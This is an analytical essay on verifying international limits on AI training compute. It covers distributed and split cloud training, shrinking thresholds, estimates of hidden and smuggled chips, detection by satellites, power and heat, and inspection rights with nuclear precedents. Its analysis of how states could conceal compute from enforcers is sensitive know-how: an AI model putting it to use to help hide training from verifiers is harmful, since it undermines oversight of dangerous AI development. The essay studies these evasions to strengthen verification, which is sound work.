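In April 2026 MIRI therefore added a limit on memory. A cluster would also need registration if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. That is the amount in 16 H100s. Each site in a distributed run has to hold all or part of the model in memory while training it, so the limit restricts how much each site can contribute. MIRI estimates that an evader would then need about five times as many sites. Rahman's full analysis, published a month later, puts the increase in the evader's costs at roughly 50%, down from the near doubling given in the April post. Rahman concludes that the memory limit makes evasion harder but not impossible.

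The extra sites help the enforcer mostly because they require more people. Technicians have to set up and maintain each site, and any of them could talk. In the simple model of leaks used earlier, a fivefold increase in staff cut the chance of keeping the project secret for three years from about 55% to 5%. Employees of a closed military program are less likely to talk, but a state running such a program would still rather guard one site than hundreds.

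There is little evidence on distributed training at this scale. The largest published run that Rahman discusses produced a model with about 72 billion parameters using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under half of what MIRI's ban would allow. Estimates for larger runs are extrapolations, and the method could work better or worse than estimated.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI through its chips, is more pessimistic. It warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. It also reports an argument by Mueller, a skeptic of compute governance, that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require controlling all the infrastructure of distributed computing. That would follow if any computer could do the work, but for now large training runs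 depend on specialized chips from a few factories. Distributed training usually needs more of these chips than training at a single site, because it is less efficient. Spreading 10,000 chips over hundreds of buildings makes the buildings harder to find, but the same 10,000 chips are still missing from the enforcer's inventory. The memory limit thus matters most if that inventory is reasonably complete.

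### Training runs split among cloud providers

An evader can also rent chips from cloud companies and split a large job into pieces that each stay below a reporting threshold. Researchers call this compute structuring, after structuring in banking, where people split deposits to avoid reports to the authorities. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to catch it, mostly using data that cloud companies already collect.

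In Seferis and Fist's method, a provider marks a job as possible training if its total computation, its speed or the traffic between its machines exceeds a preset limit. The computation limit has to be far below the legal threshold to catch fragments of a larger training run. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest marking jobs from 10^24. The method then adds up a customer's marked jobs, whether they ran one after another or side by side while exchanging data, and calls for an inspection if the total is too high. A customer can disguise a job by adding irrelevant activity, but this cannot reduce the computation that the training requires.

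They conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical. They find that it would fail in one case, if the pieces of a frontier model could be trained with almost no exchange of data between them. They think this is unlikely, partly because the distributed training experiments they looked at used models of at most a billion parameters. The 72-billion-parameter run weakens that reason, although its sites did exchange data.

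The method also depends on cooperation. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that all verify their customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that without such sharing, detecting a job split among providers is "challenging," which is consistent with their result. Seferis and Fist consider the main obstacle political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. Even with full cooperation, the method covers only rented chips. It would mainly stop companies and smaller groups, since a state with its own hidden data center would have no reason to rent.

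Seferis and Fist also don't claim that their method makes evasion impossible. They assume that a developer wants a finished model within about 18 months, and they consider the method effective if it delays an evader to three years or more, because the frontier will have advanced by then. That reasoning fails under an agreement that has halted frontier development, because an evader who needs three years could still end up ahead of everyone who complied.

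### How better algorithms erode a threshold

If algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g^t after t years. Over three years, it falls 27-fold if algorithms improve threefold per year and 216-fold if they improve sixfold. The table applies several rates to a capability that takes 10,000 H100e today, with the training time held constant.

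| Improvement per year | Fall in three years | H100e needed after three years | Years until 16 H100e are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.4-fold | about 3,000 | 16 |
| 2.5-fold | 16-fold | 640 | 7 |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 370 | 5.9 |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | 46 | 3.6 |
| 9-fold | 729-fold | 14 | 2.9 |
| 60-fold | 216,000-fold | less than 1 | 1.6 |

Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a common estimate of about threefold per year, and adds that the computing power a dollar buys rises by about 1.3-fold per year. The table leaves out this second effect because it counts compute in H100e, but cheaper computing power still makes a project cheaper. Together, the two effects would reduce the cost of reaching a given capability almost 60-fold in three years,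 from a little over $300 million for 10,000 chips to about $5 million.

Barnett gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold per year, so the common estimate is at its lower end. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates into a central rate of about 2.5-fold, with a range from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. However, Tadepalli gives the most weight to the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead estimates how much capability improves each year for the same training budget. The estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its own scale, a sixteenfold spread.

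The estimates differ partly because they include different improvements. The threefold estimate covers pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Anthropic has informally estimated that improvements made after pretraining add another threefold gain per year. If both are right and the gains multiply, the total gain is ninefold per year, and in under three years 16 H100e would be able to do what takes 10,000 now.

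Algorithmic progress may also be slower for small projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that at 10^16 FLOP, the gain over ten years could be only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold per year, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. 10^16 FLOP is a millionth of the computation at which MIRI's monitoring would begin, so the result is weak evidence of the exact rate near the thresholds. But it is a reason to doubt the bottom of the table. If many algorithmic improvements help only in large runs, an evader with 16 chips would not benefit from all of them.

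The same study attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Progress that depends on a few large steps is harder to plan for than a smooth trend. A threshold could work for several years and then fail within months of one discovery.

An enforcer could respond by lowering the threshold each year, as Scher and colleagues allow, but it could not do so for long. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, developers could match DeepSeek-R1 with less than 10^24 FLOP after about 15 months. The enforcer would have to lower the ban from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring now begins, within about four years to keep prohibiting the same capabilities. A limit of 16 H100s lowered at the same rate would reach a single chip in two and a half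 years, and inspectors would have to look for individual computers. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Research that needs few chips

The alternative is to slow the improvement of algorithms. Limits on chips might do some of this, since researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined how much these limits would slow progress. It cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the paper that introduced each one to estimate the computation and hardware behind it.

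A limit of 8 H100s would have ruled out only about half of these innovations. On MIRI's reading of the same data, about two-thirds came from work that used less computing power than 16 H100s, and about two-thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI's limits on chips and training would have prevented only about one-third. The transformer came from experiments on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips, which together had less than 1% of the computing power of 16 H100s. MIRI's limits would therefore have allowed the change behind most of the gains that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured, without anyone having to register a cluster.

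The two-thirds figure could be too high or too low. Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the final papers, but researchers also use computation on failed experiments and on checking that a method still works at larger scale, so the limits might have prevented more than one-third. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully or looked for ideas that needed less computation to test. The study also left out the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

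Limits on chips may become more effective in the future. Barnett found that the computation behind innovations that needed a meaningful amount of it grew about 2.5-fold per year. If trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take around 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, well above MIRI's limit on unregistered clusters. The draft agreement would also restrict monitored runs above 10^22 FLOP to approved techniques, so a covert team could test new ones at that scale only on hidden chips.

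Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification. Barnett agrees in a 2026 paper that some restrictions on research would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Even successful restrictions would probably not stop progress completely. After corresponding with Scher and colleagues, Rahman assumed that algorithms would still improve by 50% per year under their agreement. The agreement might have to last for decades, but at that rate, a capability that takes 10,000 H100e today would need only 16 H100e after about 16 years.

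If research is restricted too, the enforcer must also search for hidden research. Accounting for chips can show how large a hidden data center could be, but it can't show that nobody is working on better algorithms, because that work may need only a small, legal cluster. Barnett suggests keeping track of leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. Few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if they disappeared into a secret program. But a state that refuses to open its military data centers may also refuse to open its classified research programs, and then its rivals could not be sure that it had no secret AI program.

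Interviews with researchers would become much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves. An enforcer would then have to monitor what existing models were doing, including those running on clusters too small to require registration. Tadepalli notes that AI companies already report doing research faster by using AI internally.

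## How much computing power could be hidden

Premise 3 of the objection is that an evader can hide a project at acceptable cost. Under present methods, that depends mainly on how many chips a state can keep away from the enforcer. In the earlier example, the smallest significant project required about 8,000 H100s, and every published estimate of how much computing power might escape control is higher than that.

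The price of chips would probably not deter a large state. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost a little over $3 billion. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would raise the total to about $5 billion to $6 billion. Delay and the risk of discovery are more serious obstacles, and both depend on how the enforcer searches.

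### Following chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centers, because the data centers may be hard to detect and distributed training lets many small ones work as a single large one. Chips are also closer than buildings to the activity the rules restrict, and only a few companies make them. An enforcer should still do both, but the report expects chip tracking to be more reliable.

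Tracking means making an inventory of existing chips and then monitoring each one. New chips are easier to track because few plants make them. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90%. They add that probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips, that ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print such chips, and that two or three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could film the production lines, count components at several stages and check that defective parts are scrapped. A secret factory would therefore need machines and memory from companies that the enforcer already watches, although China's growing domestic supply chain weakens this advantage.

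Chips sold before an agreement are harder to trace, because sales records identify the first buyer, who may have resold them. Comparing records can still reveal missing chips, as in one case from Epoch AI's database. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own catalog of the company's sites included only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 chips have the computing power of about 111,000 H100e, more than enough for a significant project. The comparison doesn't show where they are. The allegation that they went to China is unproven, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

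After the first count, the enforcer has to notice if a chip moves. The simple method is to put cameras in the data center. Servers in known places could also send each chip a signal and time the reply, which shows the farthest away the chip could be. This fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to identify itself, because another device could then answer in its place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore says that such location checks probably require more secure chips. Chips already in use would need an added processor.

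The inventory also depends on what counts as an AI chip. US export controls define one by its total performance, its performance relative to its size, or whether it is marketed for data centers, and officials have already had to revise the definition. Most gaming chips fall outside it. If an evader could pool enough of them for a large training run, an inventory could account for every data-center chip and still miss the project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice anyone gathering gaming chips on that scale, but warns that frontier AI may not always need specialized hardware.

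### Small errors in a large inventory

The world has so many AI chips that even an accurate inventory leaves a large number unexplained. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling to China is 660,000 H100e, about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of around 22 million. The AI Futures Project's scenario has about 200 million at the start of 2029. A 1% error in an inventory of 20 million H100e would leave 200,000 unexplained, while an error of only 0.25% in an inventory of 200 million would leave 500,000.

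To keep the number of unexplained chips below 10,000, the enforcer could lose track of no more than one chip in 2,000 if the total stock is 20 million, and one in 20,000 if it is 200 million. The inventory is therefore much easier to balance if the agreement starts early, when there are fewer chips.

The agreement determines whether the number of hidden chips or their share of the total matters more. Under a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose, nobody else advances, so the evader only needs enough chips to reach a dangerous capability eventually. Plan A lets licensed developers continue, so the share matters more. The AI Futures Project wants those developers to progress mainly by adding chips, because better algorithms can leak to a covert project, while chips in a monitored data center can't. In its scenario, about half of the 200 million H100e go to AI research and development,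 so a covert project with 500,000 would have about half a percent as much computing power as all legal research.

### Published estimates of hidden chips

The main public figures measure different things.

| Estimate | H100e | What it counts | Date | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI researcher's guess | 10,000 to 500,000 | Chips that escape monitoring for any reason | After monitoring begins; no year given | Governments with the will to verify strictly |
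| AI Futures Project's estimate | Median about 1.5 million; 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% of world compute | Chips that China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence | Start of the agreement | China begins a year ahead; both sides are competent; no allowance for later detection |
| AI Futures Project's scenario | About 500,000 | The covert project in one branch of the story | 2029, with a world stock of about 200 million | The authors chose one possible outcome |
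| Epoch AI | Median 660,000; 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million | Chips physically smuggled into China against US export controls | Total through 2025 | Public sources reveal 10% to 80% of diverted chips |

MIRI's figure comes from a member of its Technical Governance Team, who prefaces it with "Nobody knows." It includes pooled gaming chips and chips that owners hid before the agreement. Because it is a total, it could mean thousands of chips held by one evader or a few chips in each of thousands of offices.

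The AI Futures Project's numbers are much higher mainly because they refer to a later and larger stock of computing power. If China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the 22 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025, it would get 22,000 to about 310,000 H100e, which is within MIRI's range. This agreement only weakly supports either figure, since both groups relied heavily on judgment. Members of the AI Futures Project say that their intuitions about covert projects differed and that they remain substantially uncertain.

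The project's estimate covers the chips China could take "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation," so some of them could be in places that American intelligence already suspects. An enforcer willing to act on strong suspicion would therefore face a smaller hidden stock than one that waits for proof.

### How the Plan A figures fit together

Astral Codex Ten's essay says that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips. It treats the other 1.5% as the most that China could hide, and that share is close to the top of the AI Futures Project's 80% interval. The project's median of 1.5 million H100e is a separate figure from the 1.5%. If the median refers to the scenario's stock of 200 million, it is 0.75% of world compute, near the middle of the interval. The 500,000 in the scenario is 0.25%, toward the low end. The figures are compatible, but a reader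 who takes 98.5% as the expected result will think the project expects twice as many hidden chips as its median implies.

The essay is less clear about what the 1.5% is a share of, since it applies the percentage first to all existing chips and then to China's. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the world's stock would have been about 330,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that China had roughly 2 million H100e, so 1.5% of its stock would have been about 30,000. The AI Futures Project gives its interval as a share of world compute, which supports the larger figure.

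According to a summary of Plan A by Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centers that states could declare. That figure describes where chips are before anyone tries to hide them, so the remaining 1% is not an estimate of how much could be hidden. Most of that 1% could be in universities and small companies with nothing to conceal, and a state might leave a large data center out of its declaration.

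The AI Futures Project also estimates, in a comment posted on the team's behalf under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the agreement. The team puts the chance that such a project would produce AI better than top human experts by 2040, without detection, at around 10%. It puts the chance that the agreement would dissolve or seriously weaken by then at more like 50%, which would make political breakdown a bigger danger to Plan A than a hidden data center.

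The 10% figure depends on progress staying fairly gradual. One reader asked what would happen if the evader found a brain-like design that needed far less computation. A member of the team replied that such sudden improvements, made with much less than frontier computing power, have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. This is a reasonable argument from past experience, but an evader with few chips would have more reason than most companies to look for such a design.

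### What chip smuggling reveals about hiding chips

Epoch AI's estimate is the only one in the table that draws on a record of actual evasion. It combines two calculations. The first uses indictments and news reports about chips leaving legitimate suppliers, and has a median of about 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the chips each one handles, and has a median of about 700,000 H100e. The two results roughly agree, as they should, because every successfully smuggled chip has to leave a supplier and reach a user.

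The evidence is weaker than the agreement suggests. Two cases, Megaspeed and a group of employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for about 90% of the H100e in the list of alleged diversions. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. Epoch AI also had to assume what share of diverted chips had come to light. It chose a median of 25%, partly because investigators find a similar share of tax evasion and corporate fraud. A share of 10% would imply eight times as many diverted chips as a share of 80%.

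A state's covert program could be harder to detect than the trade in smuggled chips. Reselling restricted chips is legal in China, so dealers can advertise. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumes that about four fifths of smuggled chips pass through middlemen whom reporters can find. A military program would not need to advertise, and it could use chips that its country had acquired legally.

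But enforcement in these cases was also weak. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security polices export controls, and its enforcement budget has shrunk in real terms while its duties have grown, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) estimates that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double the bureau's annual spending on export enforcement. Governments that regarded hidden chips as a threat to their survival would presumably spend more. The smuggling record therefore shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can evade a poorly funded effort, but not that they could evade a determined one.

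Smuggled chips also may not stay hidden, since China might declare them when an agreement begins to avoid putting it at risk. Epoch AI counts only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese customers rent abroad. A worldwide inventory would find the rented chips at the cloud companies that own them.

Discovering a smuggled shipment late still improves the inventory. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier shipments. An enforcer that fails to stop a delivery may learn two years later how many chips it contained, and can then search for a site of the right size.

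### Electricity, satellite images and heat

Running AI chips takes a lot of electricity. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts (MW) for the chips alone and about 150 MW with servers and network equipment, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need 15 MW and 500,000 would need 750 MW, around three quarters of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so they could provide the same computing power with less electricity.

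Electricity use can show that a large consumer exists, and it puts an upper limit on how many chips a site could be running. It can't show what the electricity is for, since a factory may draw as much power as a data center. Records from the public grid also leave out a site that generates its own electricity, although its generators may be visible from above.

Satellite images are better for distinguishing a data center from a factory. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the features analysts can recognize when each pixel covers 50 centimeters of ground or less. These typically include a very large hall with a flat, pale roof, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with round fans. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Images taken over months also show construction.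 In its two case studies, of data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, FAS found that official announcements did not always match activity on the ground.

Recognizing a data center in satellite images is harder than getting the images. Commercial images start at roughly $15 per square kilometer, so even a private buyer could photograph all of China once for about $140 million at the lowest price. But in hot countries, substations may be indoors, and some cooling systems have no towers. FAS concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, or roughly 33,000 to 67,000 H100s. Smaller data centers may occupy existing buildings or stand in cities, without the features that make a large campus easy to identify. The low end of MIRI's range, 10,000 H100e, is well below the size at which satellite images work best.

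Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that analysts would also struggle to determine the number, type or power consumption of chips from satellite images. FAS accepts that the images can't show indoor hardware, but considers them good enough to verify visible construction and broadly estimate a site's capacity. The disagreement matters less for finding covert projects than for measuring declared ones, because an enforcer that finds an undeclared hall with a substation and forty generators can start investigating without knowing the chip model.

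An evader with 500,000 H100s could avoid a conspicuous campus by splitting them among fifty sites of 10,000 each. An unexplained gap in the chip inventory helps the enforcer, because analysts can use its size to work out what to look for. If 30,000 H100 equivalents are missing, a single site running all of them would draw no more than about 45 MW, so the search has to include ordinary industrial buildings.

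Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, which some satellites can measure. The widely used Landsat-8 satellite has a thermal resolution of only 100 meters, and clouds often block its view. Teague and colleagues also describe a newer commercial satellite, HotSat-2, which takes thermal images day and night at 3.5 meters, fine enough to pick out a single warm building on land. The image would not show why the building was warm, so heat is most useful for checking a site that other evidence has already made suspicious. If a supposedly empty warehouse gave off heat all winter, for example, an inspection would be justified.

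Teague and colleagues conclude that an evader is less likely to put a data center under the sea than underground or in a site disguised as ordinary industry on land, mainly because large training runs need frequent repairs by hand.

### Suppliers and human sources

Suppliers know things that satellite images can't show, such as the number and model of chips a customer ordered. They can also notice when an order makes no sense. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that a company bought far more servers than it could store or use, and that most of them went to China through brokers. According to Epoch AI, the Commerce Department had put shipments to that company on hold long before the indictment became public.

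Even a supplier that checks its customers can fail to stop a diversion. One $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to make sure the equipment had been properly installed. Epoch AI nevertheless lists the order, about 2,400 chips, among those smuggled to China. A supplier's visit confirms that the chips are in a building on that day, but an enforcer can learn little from it about who owns the building or where the chips will be a year later.

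Data centers also need equipment from many other companies. Teague and colleagues cite a design for 8,192 AI chips that uses 292 network switches. Orders for switches, transformers and cooling equipment could therefore reveal a project whose chips came from an unrecorded source. But these products have many ordinary uses, and an enforcer without access to Chinese companies' records would see only what China buys from abroad. The evidence is strongest when several unusual orders can be traced to one address.

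Human sources can answer questions that the other methods leave unanswered, such as what a building is for and who gives the orders. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that whistleblower programs and interviews will work well, because they have a strong precedent and can verify many kinds of claims. Reporters learned much of what is publicly known about chip smuggling this way, by interviewing brokers, reading sales contracts and obtaining photographs of smuggled chips in China.

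A covert data center would be hard to run without people who might reveal it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Teague and colleagues explain that common repairs, such as reseating a network connector or cleaning dust from an optical fiber, require someone on site. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would fail about every half hour, so the evader would need technicians there throughout the project. It would also need researchers, who come from a small pool. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

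An informant can lead inspectors to a covert site, but informants can also lie or repeat rumors. The AI Futures Project hopes that better lie detectors and AI verification tools that protect secrets will make states very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Without such tools, it still thinks a project with 500,000 H100e would very likely be discovered, but is less sure. Its confidence depends partly on technology that nobody has yet shown to work against trained officials with a reason to deceive.

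### How a hidden stock wears out

Chips fail with use, so a hidden stock shrinks unless the evader can replace them. MIRI's researcher expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall over time, both for this reason and because monitoring will keep finding some of them. But the researcher knows of no good estimate of how long AI chips last.

Two pieces of evidence suggest a rough range for the share of chips that fail each year. Microsoft ran 864 ordinary servers in a sealed capsule on the seabed for two years, and fewer than 1% failed. Teague and colleagues report that this was about an eighth of the rate on land, which implies that up to 8% of comparable servers on land would fail in two years, or about 4% per year. Those servers contained no AI chips, which run hotter and under heavier load. The higher figure comes from the Llama 3 training run, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days. If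 each had destroyed one chip, Meta would have lost about 2.6% of its chips in that time, or 16% over a year. The true loss was probably much lower, since many such failures involve connectors and other parts that technicians can fix.

The table shows what would remain of a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e at these rates and at one in between, without replacements.

| Chips lost per year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
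|---|---|---|
| 4% | 408,000 | 332,000 |
| 10% | 295,000 | 174,000 |
| 16% | 209,000 | 87,000 |

Even at the highest loss rate, far more than 8,000 chips would remain after ten years. Wear matters more to an evader near the bottom of MIRI's range. A stock of 10,000 H100e would fall below 8,000 within two years at a loss of 16% a year, but would take more than five years at 4%.

An evader could offset the decline by replacing lost chips. If it lost 10% per year, it would need 50,000 new H100e annually to keep a stock of 500,000. If the world's factories shipped 20 million H100e in a year, that would be one in every 400. The enforcer therefore has to account accurately for new chips throughout the agreement, since diverting a small number each year could sustain a project whose hardware would otherwise wear out.

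Better algorithms also counteract wear. If 16% of the chips are lost each year, the remaining chips can do as much as the original stock if algorithms improve by 19% per year. Rahman assumed that algorithms would improve by 50% per year even under MIRI's agreement. If the evader had access to all of those improvements, the 87,000 H100e left after ten years could do work that takes about 5 million H100e today.

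## What inspection rights add

An enforcer whose chip inventory is short by 30,000 H100e knows roughly how large a site to look for, but it usually has to enter a building to be sure what is inside. Inspectors' access depends on what the other state has agreed to or what the enforcer can force it to accept.

### Four levels of access

At the lowest level, the enforcer observes from outside, using satellites, intercepted communications, informants and the records of companies under its own laws. It needs nobody's permission, but states have still made rules to protect this kind of monitoring. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 33 arms control treaties and found ten clauses that bar interference with the other side's satellites and similar monitoring, and seven that prohibit concealment. All of these clauses are in bilateral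 treaties.

Inspection of declared sites lets the enforcer visit the data centers on a state's own list. Challenge inspections extend to sites that are not on the list. The highest level is continuous presence, in which inspectors or their instruments stay at a site and the enforcer can read its records and question its staff.

The levels of inspection rights differ in which part of the search they settle. A declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a state has eleven data centers but lists only ten, and describes those ten accurately, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

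*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and others, divides the check for completeness into two tasks. Inspectors have to establish that known clusters are doing no undeclared work, such as a banned training run that the owner reports as ordinary commercial use. They also have to establish that no clusters are hidden, either in separate buildings or inside a known data center.

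The RAND paper proposes six layers of verification that could cover both tasks. Three rely on hardware: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The hardware layers can reveal a hidden cluster only indirectly, by showing that registered chips have gone missing, so they would miss one built from chips that were never registered.

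| Level of access | Is the declaration correct? | Undeclared work at known clusters | Hidden clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation from outside | Rough check of a site's size and power | Very little evidence | Can reveal large or careless projects |
| Inspection of declared sites | Confirms the number and type of chips | Weak between visits, unless monitoring devices stay behind | Only through chips missing from the inventory |
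| Challenge inspection | Adds little | Adds little | Settles whether a suspected building holds a cluster |
| Continuous presence with staff and records | Strongest check | Strongest check | Indirect leads, such as unexplained orders or staff transfers |

According to the RAND paper, a verification regime is only about as strong as its weakest task, because an evader will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching undeclared work at known clusters but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the evader will build a hidden one and face a 30% chance of being caught. More cameras at the known clusters would not raise that chance, but they would make cheating more expensive by forcing the evader to buy and staff a second data center instead of misusing one it already has. The rule is approximate because an evader could also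 combine small violations of both kinds.

Continuous presence has a well-known precedent in the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, watching every truck that left to confirm that none carried a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans could be confident about what left Votkinsk, but they learned nothing about other factories by watching its gate.

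Monitoring the gate would also reveal less at a data center than at a missile factory, because the chips stay inside and inspectors need to know what they compute. A researcher at MIRI therefore suggests placing auditors within the companies. For example, if OpenAI stopped developing new models and only built products from existing ones, American and Chinese auditors could work there to confirm it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two inspectors at each American nuclear power plant.

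Access to staff also makes it easier to keep track of leading researchers, as MIRI researcher Barnett suggests. Barnett guesses that if the 500 most important ones stopped working on frontier algorithms, progress would fall to about a third of its current rate, as long as humans still do most of the research.

Such inspectors may be hard to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. They also expect AI inspection procedures to need constant revision, whereas the chemical weapons inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work.

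### Choosing which buildings to inspect

The right to conduct challenge inspections helps little unless inspectors have some idea where to look. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate sites hides a data center, and inspectors may visit 20. If they choose at random, they have a 2% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, they would have to visit 950.

Now suppose that intelligence narrows the list to 40 sites, with a 90% chance that the right one is among them. Twenty visits cover half the list, so the chance of success is 45%. The inspectors have the same rights as before, but they are more than twenty times as likely to succeed. Visiting all 40 sites would raise the chance to 90%, but repeat visits could not raise it further, because there is a 10% chance that the data center was never on the list.

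If an enforcer initially puts the probability of a covert project at 20%, finding nothing in 20 random visits lowers it only to 19.7%. Finding nothing in 20 visits to sites on the shorter list lowers it to about 12%, and finding nothing at any of the 40 sites on that list lowers it to about 2.4%.

Reserving some visits for random sites that intelligence does not suspect could protect against a shared blind spot, but it would be a poor use of visits in this example. If five of the 20 visits went to such sites, the chance of success would fall from 45% to 34%, because those five together would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the data center. Random visits are useful when there are few candidates, as there might be if the enforcer is looking for very large sites.

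An evader that spreads its chips over many buildings gives inspectors more sites to find. If fifty of the 1,000 candidates were hidden sites, twenty random visits would find at least one about 64% of the time. But smaller sites fit into more kinds of building, so the list of candidates would also grow. With 10,000 candidates, the chance would fall to about 10%. Finding one site would expose only 2% of the chips, unless its staff or records led inspectors to the others.

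Nuclear inspectors also depend on leads. The IAEA looks for secret facilities using voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and its own more limited information, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). The tips make the search far more efficient, but they often come from rivals of the suspected state, which can then dismiss them as hostile.

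A state must also be willing to demand an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states have not invoked formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. They suggest that unusual patterns in computing data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. In an agreement between the United States and China, the suspect would itself be a great power, which makes the problem worse. An automatic trigger might help, but much of the data on electricity and cloud computing would have to come from the suspect's own territory.

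The inspected state can also refuse access. In February 1993, the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The agency learned nothing new about what was in the buildings, but the refusal strengthened the suspicion. The RAND paper notes that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so a state that blocks inspectors at least gives up the appearance of compliance.

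### What nuclear inspectors missed

The history of nuclear inspections shows how much difference these rights make. The table covers four cases in which a state kept nuclear work secret.

| Case | Access at the time | How long it stayed hidden | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment program | Declared sites only | About nine years, from 1982 to 1991 | Defectors, and inspections that the UN Security Council imposed after the Gulf War |
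| South Africa's nuclear weapons | None at the enrichment plant until 1991 | About 15 years, from the first highly enriched uranium in 1978 to 1993 | The president announced it, after the state had dismantled the weapons |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | Declared sites only | About two years for the plant, about 18 for the wider centrifuge program | An exiled opposition group revealed it in August 2002 |
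| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | Declared sites only | About two to three years, to September 2009 | Western intelligence agencies found it, and Iran declared it shortly before they went public |

Routine inspection of declared sites uncovered none of these. The information came from informants, foreign intelligence, a lost war or the government itself, and inspectors then confirmed it and filled in the details.

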